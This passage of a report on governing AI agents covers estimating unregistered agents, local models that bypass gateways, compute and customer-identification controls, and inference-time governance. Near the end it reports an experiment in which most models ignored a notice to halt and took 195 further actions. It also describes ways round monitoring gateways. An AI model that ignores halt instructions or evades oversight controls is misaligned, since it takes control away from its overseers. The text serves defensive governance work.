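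### Estimating how many agents nobody registered

The invoice can't show how many agents are behind the missing calls. When Microsoft previewed its agent identity service in 2025, it learned that few organisations knew how many agents they had. An organisation can estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more, and the share of the second catch that is marked indicates what share of the population they marked the first time.

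In a capture-recapture estimate of the number of agents, the registry is the first sample and an independent sweep is the second. Suppose the registry lists 400 agents. A sweep of devices and network logs, done without consulting the registry, finds 150 agents, of which 120 are registered.

The sweep therefore found 120 of the 400 registered agents, or 30%. It also found 30 unregistered ones. If it finds unregistered agents at the same 30% rate, there must be about 100 of them, and about 500 agents in all. The usual formula gives the same answer:

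total ≈ registered × found by the sweep ÷ found in both = 400 × 150 ÷ 120 = 500

The gateway then covers at most 80% of agents, since some registered agents may not be using it. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could by chance be from about 465 to 535, so between 65 and 135 agents could be unregistered.

The most doubtful assumption is that the sweep finds unregistered agents as easily as registered ones. Someone who avoids registering an agent may also run it where a scan won't find it. Suppose there are 200 unregistered agents, and the sweep misses 100 of them because they run inside WSL 2 or for only a few seconds at a time. If it finds 30 of the other 100, its results are the same as before, with 150 agents found and 120 of them registered. The estimate is still 500, but the true total is 600. The estimate is too low because the data can't be used to estimate how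 many agents are hidden from both the registry and the sweep.

Other mistakes push the estimate too high. If 50 of the registered agents no longer run, the sweep could not have found them, so the calculation should include only the other 350. The estimate then falls to about 438 agents, 88 of them unregistered. If the sweep records ten registered agents under different names and nobody matches them to their entries, the overlap drops to 110 and the estimate rises to 545. A sweep that covers only laptops will also mislead if most registered agents run on servers, because it will find only a small share of them and so inflate the estimate of unregistered agents. The organisation should clean up the registry and match names before calculating the estimate, and should sweep every kind of machine on which its agents run.

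Before the next sweep, the security team could also test its coverage by starting 20 harmless, unregistered agents without telling whoever runs the sweep. Ten would be ordinary scripts, and ten would run inside WSL 2 or for only a few seconds at a time. If the sweep finds three of the ordinary scripts and none of the others, the 30% rate applies only to ordinary scripts, and the estimate of 100 unregistered agents leaves out those that run inside WSL 2 or only briefly.

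## Self-hosted models and what can still be controlled

An agent that runs its model on its own machine doesn't need a model provider, so cancelling provider keys and blocking providers' addresses won't stop it. How much a gateway can still control depends on who runs the model and where.

### Three cases

The gateway works fully when the organisation hosts the model itself and puts it behind the gateway. PayPal does this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Sasidharan and colleagues note that a caller doesn't need to know whether a model runs on PayPal's servers or a provider's, and the identity check is the same for both.

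A company that routes calls to its own models through the gateway has to make its model server accept connections only from the gateway. Otherwise anyone on the internal network who knows the server's address can skip the identity check. There is no provider invoice to check the gateway's log against, so the company should compare the log with the server's own count of requests. It also has to set an internal price for its models, because a spending limit in dollars has no effect on calls without a price.

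When staff run a model on a laptop, a workstation or a home computer, the gateway receives none of the model calls. The company can inspect its own machines for signs of a model, but it usually can't inspect employees' personal computers.

Model calls also bypass the gateway when an outsider runs the model. The outsider may be an attacker, or a customer whose shopping agent runs on a home computer. The company can't inspect the outsider's machine and can only decide which requests its own systems accept.

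Some companies use open-weight models through an outside provider instead of hosting them. Fireworks, one such provider, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A company can route calls to Fireworks through its gateway, just as it can with calls to OpenAI.

### Why companies host their own models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They consider the trend a security risk, but their report says companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

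IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so a search for such payments would not reveal that they use these models.

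These are ordinary business decisions, and a policy that treated every self-hosted model as misconduct would apply to them too. The chairs are right that keeping an inventory is difficult, because people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product. A company should therefore record a hash of each approved model's files, since the name in a request may not show which model is answering.

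### Why local model calls escape the gateway

Ollama, a popular free program for running models on a user's own computer, loads the model's parameters into memory and starts a small server at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. The agent sends its prompt to that address and gets the reply from it. Because the request never leaves the machine, no firewall or company proxy can log it. There is also no provider account to close or key to cancel. Kandakatla, an engineer writing for VentureBeat, points out that an employee could switch off the Wi-Fi and carry on working.

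Moving an agent from a provider's model to a local one can be easy. The download page for a leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes commands for starting a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so an agent written for OpenAI's models may need little more than a new address. *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* (2026) describes an agent for particle physicists that can use a local model, a model on the user's own remote server or a commercial service. Users can switch between these without changing the code that builds their physics models. If a gateway refused such an agent's model calls, the user could change a setting and continue with a self-hosted model.

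A model on a rented server or a colleague's workstation is easier to control, because calls to it have to cross a network. If egress control lets the agent reach only the gateway, direct calls to the model will fail. Egress control has no effect on a model running on the same machine as the agent.

### How much memory a model needs

Hardware limits which models staff can run. A model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed, and its parameters take up most of the space:

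memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release parameters at 16 bits or 8 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop with 16 GB |
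| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A good gaming graphics card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A laptop with 64 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Several linked servers |

Real files are somewhat larger because the most common 4-bit format also stores scaling values, which bring a 70-billion-parameter model to about 42 GB. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this is about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 10.5 GB for a prompt of 32,000 tokens. The total is about 53 GB, which leaves little room for anything else on a 64 GB laptop. Agents tend to need more of this working memory because they add the result of each tool call to the prompt.

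Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, they alone would fill 18 Nvidia H100 accelerators with 80 GB each.

### What open-weight agents can do

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of model ability, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A public closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's parameters in November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo,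 was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can handle, and concludes that both kinds can do tasks of under eight hours. That covers most of what a company would ask of an agent.

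Kimi K3.1 Pro works well as an agent. It completed 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. In a longer project, Kimi improved the controls of a simulated human body over 167 assignments. The body collapsed within seconds at first but could walk for 11.2 seconds by the end.

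Kimi K3.1 Pro does less well in everyday use. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real users' sessions, such as whether users confirm that a task is done and whether commands fail. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions. For a company choosing a model, this ranking is probably a better guide than a fixed test.

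None of these results apply to the much smaller models that fit on a laptop. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters at a small software company. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis couldn't trust the models to work unsupervised. They made things up and got stuck in endless loops, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

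Small local models are improving quickly, though, so a company shouldn't rely on them being too weak to be useful. Migdał had found earlier local models disappointing but considered Qwen 3.6 27B good enough for coding on a MacBook (*Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, 2026). By November, Microsoft was offering developers a newer Qwen model of the same size for coding agents on their own hardware (Meswani, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, 2026).

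### A count of exposed models

Nobody knows how many people run models locally, but researchers have counted some of the machines that strangers can reach over the internet. In January 2026, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported that a 293-day search with Censys, an internet-scanning company, had found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, and 72% of the compressed formats found used 4 bits, so most of these machines probably had modest hardware.

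The total covers the whole period, and far fewer hosts were online at any one time. The scan found 36% of all hosts, about 63,000, only once. Another 13%, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings.

Just over 48% of the hosts, about 84,000, advertised support for tool calls. Ollama reports only whether a model can generate tool calls, not whether an agent program is there to carry them out. These hosts could therefore have served an agent, but the scan couldn't show how many did. SentinelLABS goes further than the scan supports when it takes the figure as evidence that operators have connected the hosts to other software.

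The scan also couldn't find Ollama installations that use the default settings, because they accept requests only from their own machine. A developer who installs Ollama on a work laptop and leaves the settings alone would never appear in the count. The scan missed models run with other software too. Its count is a minimum for exposed Ollama servers and gives no basis for estimating how many local models there are.

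A company can still use the same method on its own network. A scan from outside will find servers that strangers could use for free, since exposed Ollama servers often don't require a password. A scan from inside will find servers that staff share with colleagues. To find a model that accepts requests only from its own machine, the company has to check that machine directly.

### Finding a local model on a device

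Canale and Soulis's device scanner looks mainly for programs connected to known AI services, so it could easily miss an agent that uses a local model. Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense* and Kandakatla suggest other signs of such agents, but each has gaps.

| Sign | What it can miss | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Large model files, such as `.gguf` files over 2 GB | Renamed files, other formats and external drives | A model that somebody downloaded but never used |
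| Programs such as `ollama.exe` or `llama-run.exe` | Renamed programs, or a model loaded by an ordinary Python script | An approved local model |
| A server on a usual port, such as 11434 for Ollama or 1234 for LM Studio | A changed port, or a program that loads the model without starting a server | Other software, especially on ports 8000 and 8080, which web developers often use |
| Repeated heavy load on the graphics processor | Small models that run on the main processor | Video editing, design software and games |
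| Traffic to download sites such as huggingface.co | A model copied from a USB drive or downloaded at home | Downloads of data sets |

Searches for program names can flag the wrong programs. One of Splunk's sample searches finds an application called Jan by matching any program whose full path contains "jan", so it would also flag every program that runs from the personal folder of an employee called Janet. The same search looks for LangChain, which many registered agents use to call models through a gateway, so it could flag those agents too.

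Ordinary security software may not help much. In *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026), Josh McCarthy, an executive at the security company Arms Cyber, says such software looks for malicious behaviour and tends to ignore legitimate, signed programs like Ollama. His company has an interest in saying so, but the point is plausible.

Combining signs works better. A model file, a running server and bursts of GPU load at the same times are good evidence that somebody is using a local model. The scanner can then check whether an agent is using it by finding which program connects to the local server and whether that program also runs commands. It would still need to look inside virtual machines, where Canale and Soulis's scanner missed an agent.

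On managed laptops, the company can also allow only approved programs to run. This stops most casual use, but it is a heavy restriction for developers, who write and run new programs all day. They may move the work to a personal computer, where the company can't see it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues similarly that national restrictions on open-weight models push their use out of sight if there is no supervised alternative. It cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey wasn't about local models, but it suggests that a ban alone won't work.

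Kandakatla recommends an internal catalogue of approved models with checked licences and fixed versions. A company could host the larger models behind its gateway, so employees who want a private or cheap model have less reason to run their own. For staff who need to work offline, the company could approve a local model and register the agent for tool calls only.

### What an agent with a local model can still do

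An agent that switches from a provider's model to a local one still can't use the company's customer database or payment system without access that the company controls. Kodathala's tests suggest that this control works whichever model the agent uses.

Suppose Leila, who handles complaints at the bank from the earlier examples, installs a 27-billion-parameter model, Ollama to run it, and an agent program on a work laptop without registering the agent. The agent can read files, run commands and control a web browser. The bank's customer database and payment service accept requests from software only through the tool gateway, which holds the credentials for both. The laptop also contains a spreadsheet of 3,000 customers, exported last month.

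| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the spreadsheet | Succeeds | The data is already on the laptop |
| Change or delete Leila's files | Succeeds | The agent runs with Leila's rights on that machine |
| Look up a new customer through the gateway | Fails | The agent has no registered identity |
| Call the payment service directly | Fails | The agent doesn't have the service's credential |
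| Make a payment on a web page where Leila is signed in | Succeeds, up to Leila's limit | The page can't tell the agent from Leila |
| Upload the spreadsheet to a public website | Succeeds unless egress control blocks the site | The website doesn't ask for a bank credential |
| Draft a letter that Leila then sends | Succeeds | Leila takes the final step |

If the agent misreads a complaint or follows hidden instructions in one, the gateway stops it from searching every customer's records or sending thousands of payments through the payment service. The damage is mostly limited to what is on the laptop and what Leila can do from it.

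The signed-in web page is the largest gap. An agent that controls the browser can make a payment through Leila's session, and the bank's records will attribute it to her. The bank could require Leila to touch a physical security key before each payment, which the agent can't do. That works only if Leila checks the details before touching the key. For larger amounts, a second employee should approve the payment.

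The local agent could also get through the gateway using Leila's own access, if the gateway accepts tokens that name only an employee. It could also use a registered agent's virtual key, if the key is in a file it can read. The bank should therefore refuse tool calls from software if the calls name only a person, and keep agents' keys out of ordinary files.

The bank can reduce the remaining risk without finding the model by limiting exports, deleting old ones and blocking uploads to unapproved sites. If Leila's agent is useful, the bank can register it and allow it to look up one complaint at a time. The gateway will then record each lookup under the agent's name, but it still won't have the prompts, so it can't check whether Leila has changed the agent's instructions.

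Gated tools also limit an outsider's agent, which has no credential for the gateway. But an attacker can look for a way around the gateway, such as a flaw in a public website. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an AI hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits by itself.

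A provider that discovers such an attack can close the attacker's account, but a downloaded model runs without one. SentinelLABS notes that no central authority could switch off the servers it found. The bank still has to fix its software flaws quickly. If an intruder gets in, systems that accept software requests only through the gateway will refuse the intruder's direct calls. But an intruder who takes over a registered agent's machine can use whatever that agent is allowed to use.

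## Gating model calls compared with gating compute

A company that can't see the models on its employees' laptops might consider controlling hardware instead. Large models need accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, which are expensive and fairly easy to count. A compute gate checks who is asking before it grants access to accelerators that the company owns or rents. It catches some agents that a gateway for model calls misses, but it catches many fewer agents overall.

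### The case for gating model calls

The case for gating model calls rests on the premises that an agent can't make a new decision without a model call and that most capable models are available only through a few providers. If both are true, a check on calls to those providers covers every new decision by almost every capable agent.

An agent can do a great deal between model calls, although it needs one for most new decisions because the agent program relies on the model to choose its next step. Suppose an online shop's pricing agent makes one model call, and the model returns a plan to cut the prices of 8,000 products, with instructions for handling failed updates. The agent program can store the plan and spend a week carrying it out. A gateway for model calls would forward that one reply and then have nothing to check, even when an update fails, because the plan already includes instructions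 for that case.

The agent could also write a script that matches a competitor's prices every night, and leave it running on a server. The script never calls a model, and it would keep changing prices after the shop had retired the agent. If the competitor listed a television at $1 by mistake, the script would copy that price. The gateway's log may contain the script's text, because the model wrote it, but nobody can tell from the log whether the script is still running.

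Sometimes the gateway's check shows little about who decided to make a call. An unregistered program could send prompts to a registered agent, which would call the model under the agent's identity. If a provider runs a whole agent on its own servers, a single customer request may start hundreds of model calls there, but the customer's gateway checks only that request.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued that companies offering agents or models as a service probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, because they had the most capable models and were convenient to use. They are still convenient, but the argument is weaker now that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one.

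A weaker model can also make up for some of its weakness by using more computation on each question, for example by producing many answers and combining them. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that used such a method to match o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These models are now old, and *Position* says extra computation can replace model quality only within limits. Still, a 4-billion-parameter model runs on almost any laptop, so someone willing to wait longer for answers could use this method at home.

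A gate on model calls covers only the new decisions of agents whose models are behind the gate. For a company whose staff mostly use commercial models, those are still most of its agents.

### The case for gating compute

The case for gating compute starts from a premise that is harder to dispute: every model call needs hardware, whoever owns the model and whatever its licence allows. An employee who copies a model's parameters in minutes still can't copy the accelerator needed to run them.

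Cloud companies are well placed to operate such a gate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that these companies already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. A customer can give a false name, but would find it very hard to falsify the billing record. The cloud company can also end the customer's access at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with selling chips abroad, since a government can't recall a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it.

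An agent that uses a commercial model needs little hardware of its own. The agent program sends text, waits for a reply and runs a few commands, so an old laptop can run it. The model runs on accelerators in a data centre that the model provider owns or rents. If a company checked every accelerator it controlled, it would not find this agent, even if the agent made 10,000 model calls a day.

The cloud company hosting the provider's model wouldn't find the agent either. It would see one very large customer, the provider, running accelerators around the clock. Heim and colleagues focus on companies that rent out hardware. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, although they say similar controls could apply to those services.

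A compute gate has trouble telling agents apart even when a customer rents accelerators directly. Suppose a customer rents eight, runs an open-weight model on them and lets 50 agents use it. The bill would show eight accelerators for 24 hours whether the customer had 50 agents, had one busy agent or was training a small model. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a cloud company to cut off the whole account, but they say it can't target a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which cloud companies normally avoid. Picking out one of the 50 agents would be harder still.

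Cloud companies can get some information about a job from patterns in the hardware's activity. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job was using with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so accuracy would probably be lower with real customers. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The classifiers also can't tell whether an agent is registered, because registration isn't visible in a chip's power consumption.

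### Five workloads and three gates

Suppose a company gates model calls, tool calls and compute. Its model gateway is the only route from its network to commercial model providers. Its tool gateway holds the credentials for company systems. Nobody can use the company's accelerators, or rent more on its accounts, without saying which agent or project will use them.

| Workload | Model-call gate | Tool-call gate | Compute gate |
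|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a commercial model | Yes | Yes | No, the accelerators belong to the provider or its cloud company |
| Open-weight agent on rented accelerators | Only if the agent has to reach the model through the gateway | Yes | Yes, but it sees a rental, not an agent |
| Open-weight agent on a laptop | No | Yes | No, the laptop is ordinary office equipment |
| Agent inside purchased software | No, the supplier makes the model calls | Yes | No, the supplier arranges the hardware |
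| Script with no model | No, there are no model calls | Yes | No, it needs no accelerator |

"Yes" in the tool column applies only to calls to the company systems behind the tool gateway.

Of the five workloads, the model-call gate reliably covers one and sometimes a second. The compute gate covers only one, but it can catch an agent that the model-call gate misses when somebody runs the agent and its model together on one rented machine. Both gates miss the laptop agent, the purchased software and the script. Only the tool-call gate can catch all five, and only when they try to use a company system.

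These workloads aren't equally common. If 90 of a company's 100 agents use commercial models, four use rented accelerators, three run on laptops and three are inside purchased software, the model-call gate covers between 90 and 94 agents and the compute gate covers four. At a research laboratory that runs open-weight models on its own cluster, the compute gate might cover nearly all of its agents. The laboratory would still want a model gateway in front of the cluster, because the compute gate can't distinguish between agents that share the cluster.

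For most companies, gating model calls covers far more agents than gating compute, and the next step is to gate tool calls. The company should require an identity from every program that uses the tool gateway, including ordinary scripts, because a price change looks the same at the gateway whether a model has just chosen it or a script is repeating last month's instructions. If the pricing agent's script has its own identity and a named owner, somebody can at least find out why it is running.

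### The same gates across a whole society

Across a whole society, model providers could gate model calls and cloud companies could gate compute. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that the businesses agents deal with, such as banks and online shops, could gate tool calls. For example, a bank might accept an agent's transactions only if the agent carries an identifier from a trusted company.

Coverage of the five workloads would be somewhat different under a national compute gate. Commercial models run on accelerators in large data centres, so the gate would cover the hardware behind most agents that use them, including many inside purchased software. But it would identify the model provider or the supplier, and perhaps neither would know which agent made a particular call. It would still miss the open-weight agent on a laptop.

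Banks and shops could encounter any of the five workloads, but they may not recognise an agent, because it can avoid the interface meant for software and use the website as a person would. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but warns that agents might forge or steal identity documents. It also warns that if useful services accept only agents from certified companies, people will have little choice about whose agents they use. An independent body could address this by certifying identifiers, as Let's Encrypt does for websites free of charge. Someone running an open-weight model at home could then get an identifier for their agent without using a large provider.

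### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

Banks have to check who their customers are under "know your customer" rules. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require the same of cloud companies that rent out AI hardware. These companies would verify each customer's registration, directors and owners, ask what the hardware was for, and keep records. They would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those with strong links to a country of concern. The government could then bar particular customers.

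The scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which they estimated would cost about $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time. Egan and Heim did not settle how to deal with the computing used to run models after training.

One agent uses far too little compute to reach a threshold of this kind. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters. An agent that processes ten million tokens a day with that model needs about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a day. By this rough calculation, one such agent would take about 130,000 years to reach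 the threshold, and 1,000 of them would take about 130 years.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch agents would defeat its purpose, because cloud companies would have to investigate huge numbers of ordinary customers. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme misses smaller models, some of which can be dangerous, and would leave those to other safeguards. They say the scheme might catch one kind of agent, an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to rent hardware to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a genuine legal entity would make it harder for such a system to rent the hardware.

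Their account of banking also gives reasons for caution. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when one bank received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and some customers began splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues suggest watching how fast each customer uses computing power as well as the total, because even part of a very large run would show up as unusually heavy use.

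Heim and colleagues took the idea further in 2024, proposing that cloud companies protect the models on their hardware, keep records of use, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The US Commerce Department had proposed a narrower rule that January. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unenacted.

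Since then the focus in Washington has been on China. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went further with an interim final rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using the chips remotely. These measures concern who may use the hardware, so they don't create anything like a register of agents.

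### Why it is harder to identify the caller of each request

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why customer identification doesn't transfer easily from renting hardware to calling models. A company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer that commits to a long job. Model calls are small and very numerous, and software generates many of them.

A cloud company can take two weeks to check a customer who is about to spend $50 million, while a model provider has a few milliseconds to check each call. That is enough time to verify a credential but not to investigate the caller, so the investigation has to happen earlier, when somebody registers the agent. A company can investigate and register a few hundred agents of its own, but a provider would have to rely on its customers to register theirs.

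The account holder may also be several steps away from the agent. Suppose a software company sells a bookkeeping agent to 10,000 small businesses and pays for all the model calls through one account. Even if the provider has thoroughly identified the software company, it may not know which business's agent sent a particular request. It would need the software company to pass on an identity for each agent, and a reason to trust those identities. A dishonest user can also spread requests over many accounts, much as bank customers split their transactions.

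Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all authenticate accounts and can trace requests to them, but doesn't count this as full customer identification. Tracing a request to an account also doesn't establish the identity of the agent that made it.

### Twenty ways to govern models in use

Ansari's September 2026 paper examines inference-time governance, which means governing models while people are using them. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose extra duties based on the amount of computing used in training. Ansari argues that this approach misses what happens after training, when a developer gives a model tools or lets it reason for longer.

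The paper sorts 20 mechanisms into three groups. Six monitor what a model is doing, for example by counting tokens or identifying the account. Seven help verify the evidence from monitoring, for example by signing a record of each tool call. The other seven enforce limits, including access control, rate limits, rules about which actions an agent may take, and an off-switch. A gateway that requires registered identities would combine at least six of the 20: token counting, account identification and the four enforcement mechanisms just listed.

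Ansari rated how ready each mechanism is, mainly from documentation that the four companies had published by May 2026. Fifteen have a commercial foundation, meaning that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production. Two need integration work that might take two or three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative. These ratings support the view that a gateway needs no new inventions, but a commercial foundation is an easy standard to meet. For example, Ansari counts reports on a model's abilities as ready, even though no provider offers reports that an outsider could verify cryptographically.

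Ansari then assessed whether each mechanism would hold up against attackers of low, medium and high capability in four roles. The two roles that matter most for a gateway are the user, who sends requests to a model, and the deployer, who runs the service that answers them. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate.

| Attacker | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
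|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Against a highly capable deployer, such as a state, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three offer partial protection: running the model in sealed hardware that can prove what it is running, signing tool calls, and limiting the rate of requests. The rating for rate limits looks generous, because a state with its own data centres could probably reach commercial scale without the commercial platform that Ansari argues it would need.

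The main reason for the zero is that a state can run the model on its own machines, out of any provider's reach. But an employee with an open-weight model on a laptop can do the same. Ansari based the ratings on commercial services and treated local models as a gap in coverage, without rating them separately. The nine mechanisms that work against a weak deployer may therefore be no help against that employee.

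Another of Ansari's roles is the fine-tuner, who retrains a model to remove its safeguards. This attack is less of a threat to an identity gate, because a separate gateway will still reject a call without a valid credential even if the retrained model no longer refuses the request. Ansari notes that such external controls can survive retraining, although the ratings don't reflect this.

One person initially made all of these ratings. As a check, a second rater independently scored the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rated the other two, signed tool calls and readable reasoning, one step lower. Using the lower ratings would reduce the number of mechanisms with a commercial foundation from 15 to 13.

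The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. It was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that neither figure is precise with only seven mechanisms. The check covered readiness but not the ratings against attackers, so the zero for powerful deployers is one person's assessment. That zero is still easy to believe, because the argument about self-hosting doesn't depend on fine distinctions between ratings.

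### When one gate can replace the other

Ansari also compares the 20 mechanisms with 20 hardware controls from an earlier paper. Nine have a close counterpart in hardware. Limiting a customer's requests, for instance, resembles slowing down the customer's chips. Three others depend on hardware controls to work. Keeping model calls inside one country, for example, requires reliable evidence of where the chips are. One has a counterpart that works too differently to replace it, and seven have no counterpart.

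From the nine close pairs, Ansari derives a "conditional substitution principle". It holds that a regulator can use either member of a pair and get comparable coverage, provided that two conditions hold:

- The activity that the regulator cares about happens mainly at the stage where the control applies, either training or use.
- Developers have only a limited ability to replace computing during training with computing during use.

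If a model's power comes almost entirely from training, a regulator can find out who is building the most powerful models by checking the customers who rent the largest clusters. But this check misses a developer who trains a smaller model below the threshold and gets similar results by letting it reason for much longer. A check on use can also fail, because a developer can move work from use into further training. When developers can easily switch between the two, neither check is enough alone, and Ansari argues that the three mechanisms that depend on hardware evidence become more important.

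If the compute gate applies only to training, agents fail the first condition because they act when somebody uses a model. The second condition is doubtful too, given the examples from Goemans and colleagues. So the principle itself gives no reason to expect that checking large training runs could replace checking model calls.

One weakness of the principle is that Ansari treats "hardware" and "training" as nearly the same, although the same hardware also runs finished models. A government could avoid choosing the wrong stage by identifying everyone who rents accelerators, including those who only run models, but this still wouldn't identify agents. Ansari lists identifying the caller of a model and identifying the renter of hardware as a close pair, noting that the first works for each request and the second for each account. That difference is decisive for agents. In the bookkeeping example,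 identifying the caller shows which account made the call, while identifying the renter shows who rented the data centre.

The seven mechanisms with no hardware counterpart include rules about an agent's actions, isolation of its tools and signed records of tool calls. A chip performs the same kinds of calculation whether the model is processing a refund or writing a poem, so controls on chips cannot replace a tool gateway.

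Ansari would leave self-hosted models to hardware controls. Gomes similarly favours chips that can prove what they are running, with limits on computing for work that lacks such proof. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of chips and built-in limits on their use, but it aims to stop very large training runs and acknowledges that many of the hardware controls aren't ready. Such controls might eventually reach open-weight agents on rented accelerators, but would do little about laptops people already own, which lack them.

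## Stopping an agent by refusing its calls

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. Whether that works depends on the model, so an organisation also needs a way to stop an agent that ignores the request. A gateway can do this by refusing the agent's calls, although work the agent has already started may carry on.

### Asking an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop. Its June 2026 experiment gave a simulated task with tools to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In 20 runs per model, the agent received a notice partway through telling it to halt, which it could obey or ignore. In another 20, an interceptor, a small program in the agent's loop, read every tool result and ended the loop as soon as it found the notice. Ten more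 runs per model had no notice.

When left to decide for themselves, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while each of the other five models stopped in five or fewer. The agents carried out 195 more actions after the notice arrived. The interceptor stopped all 120 of its runs with a notice and none of the 60 without one. As Munirathinam points out, it could hardly fail once the notice had arrived, so this result mainly confirms that it works with real models' tool calls.

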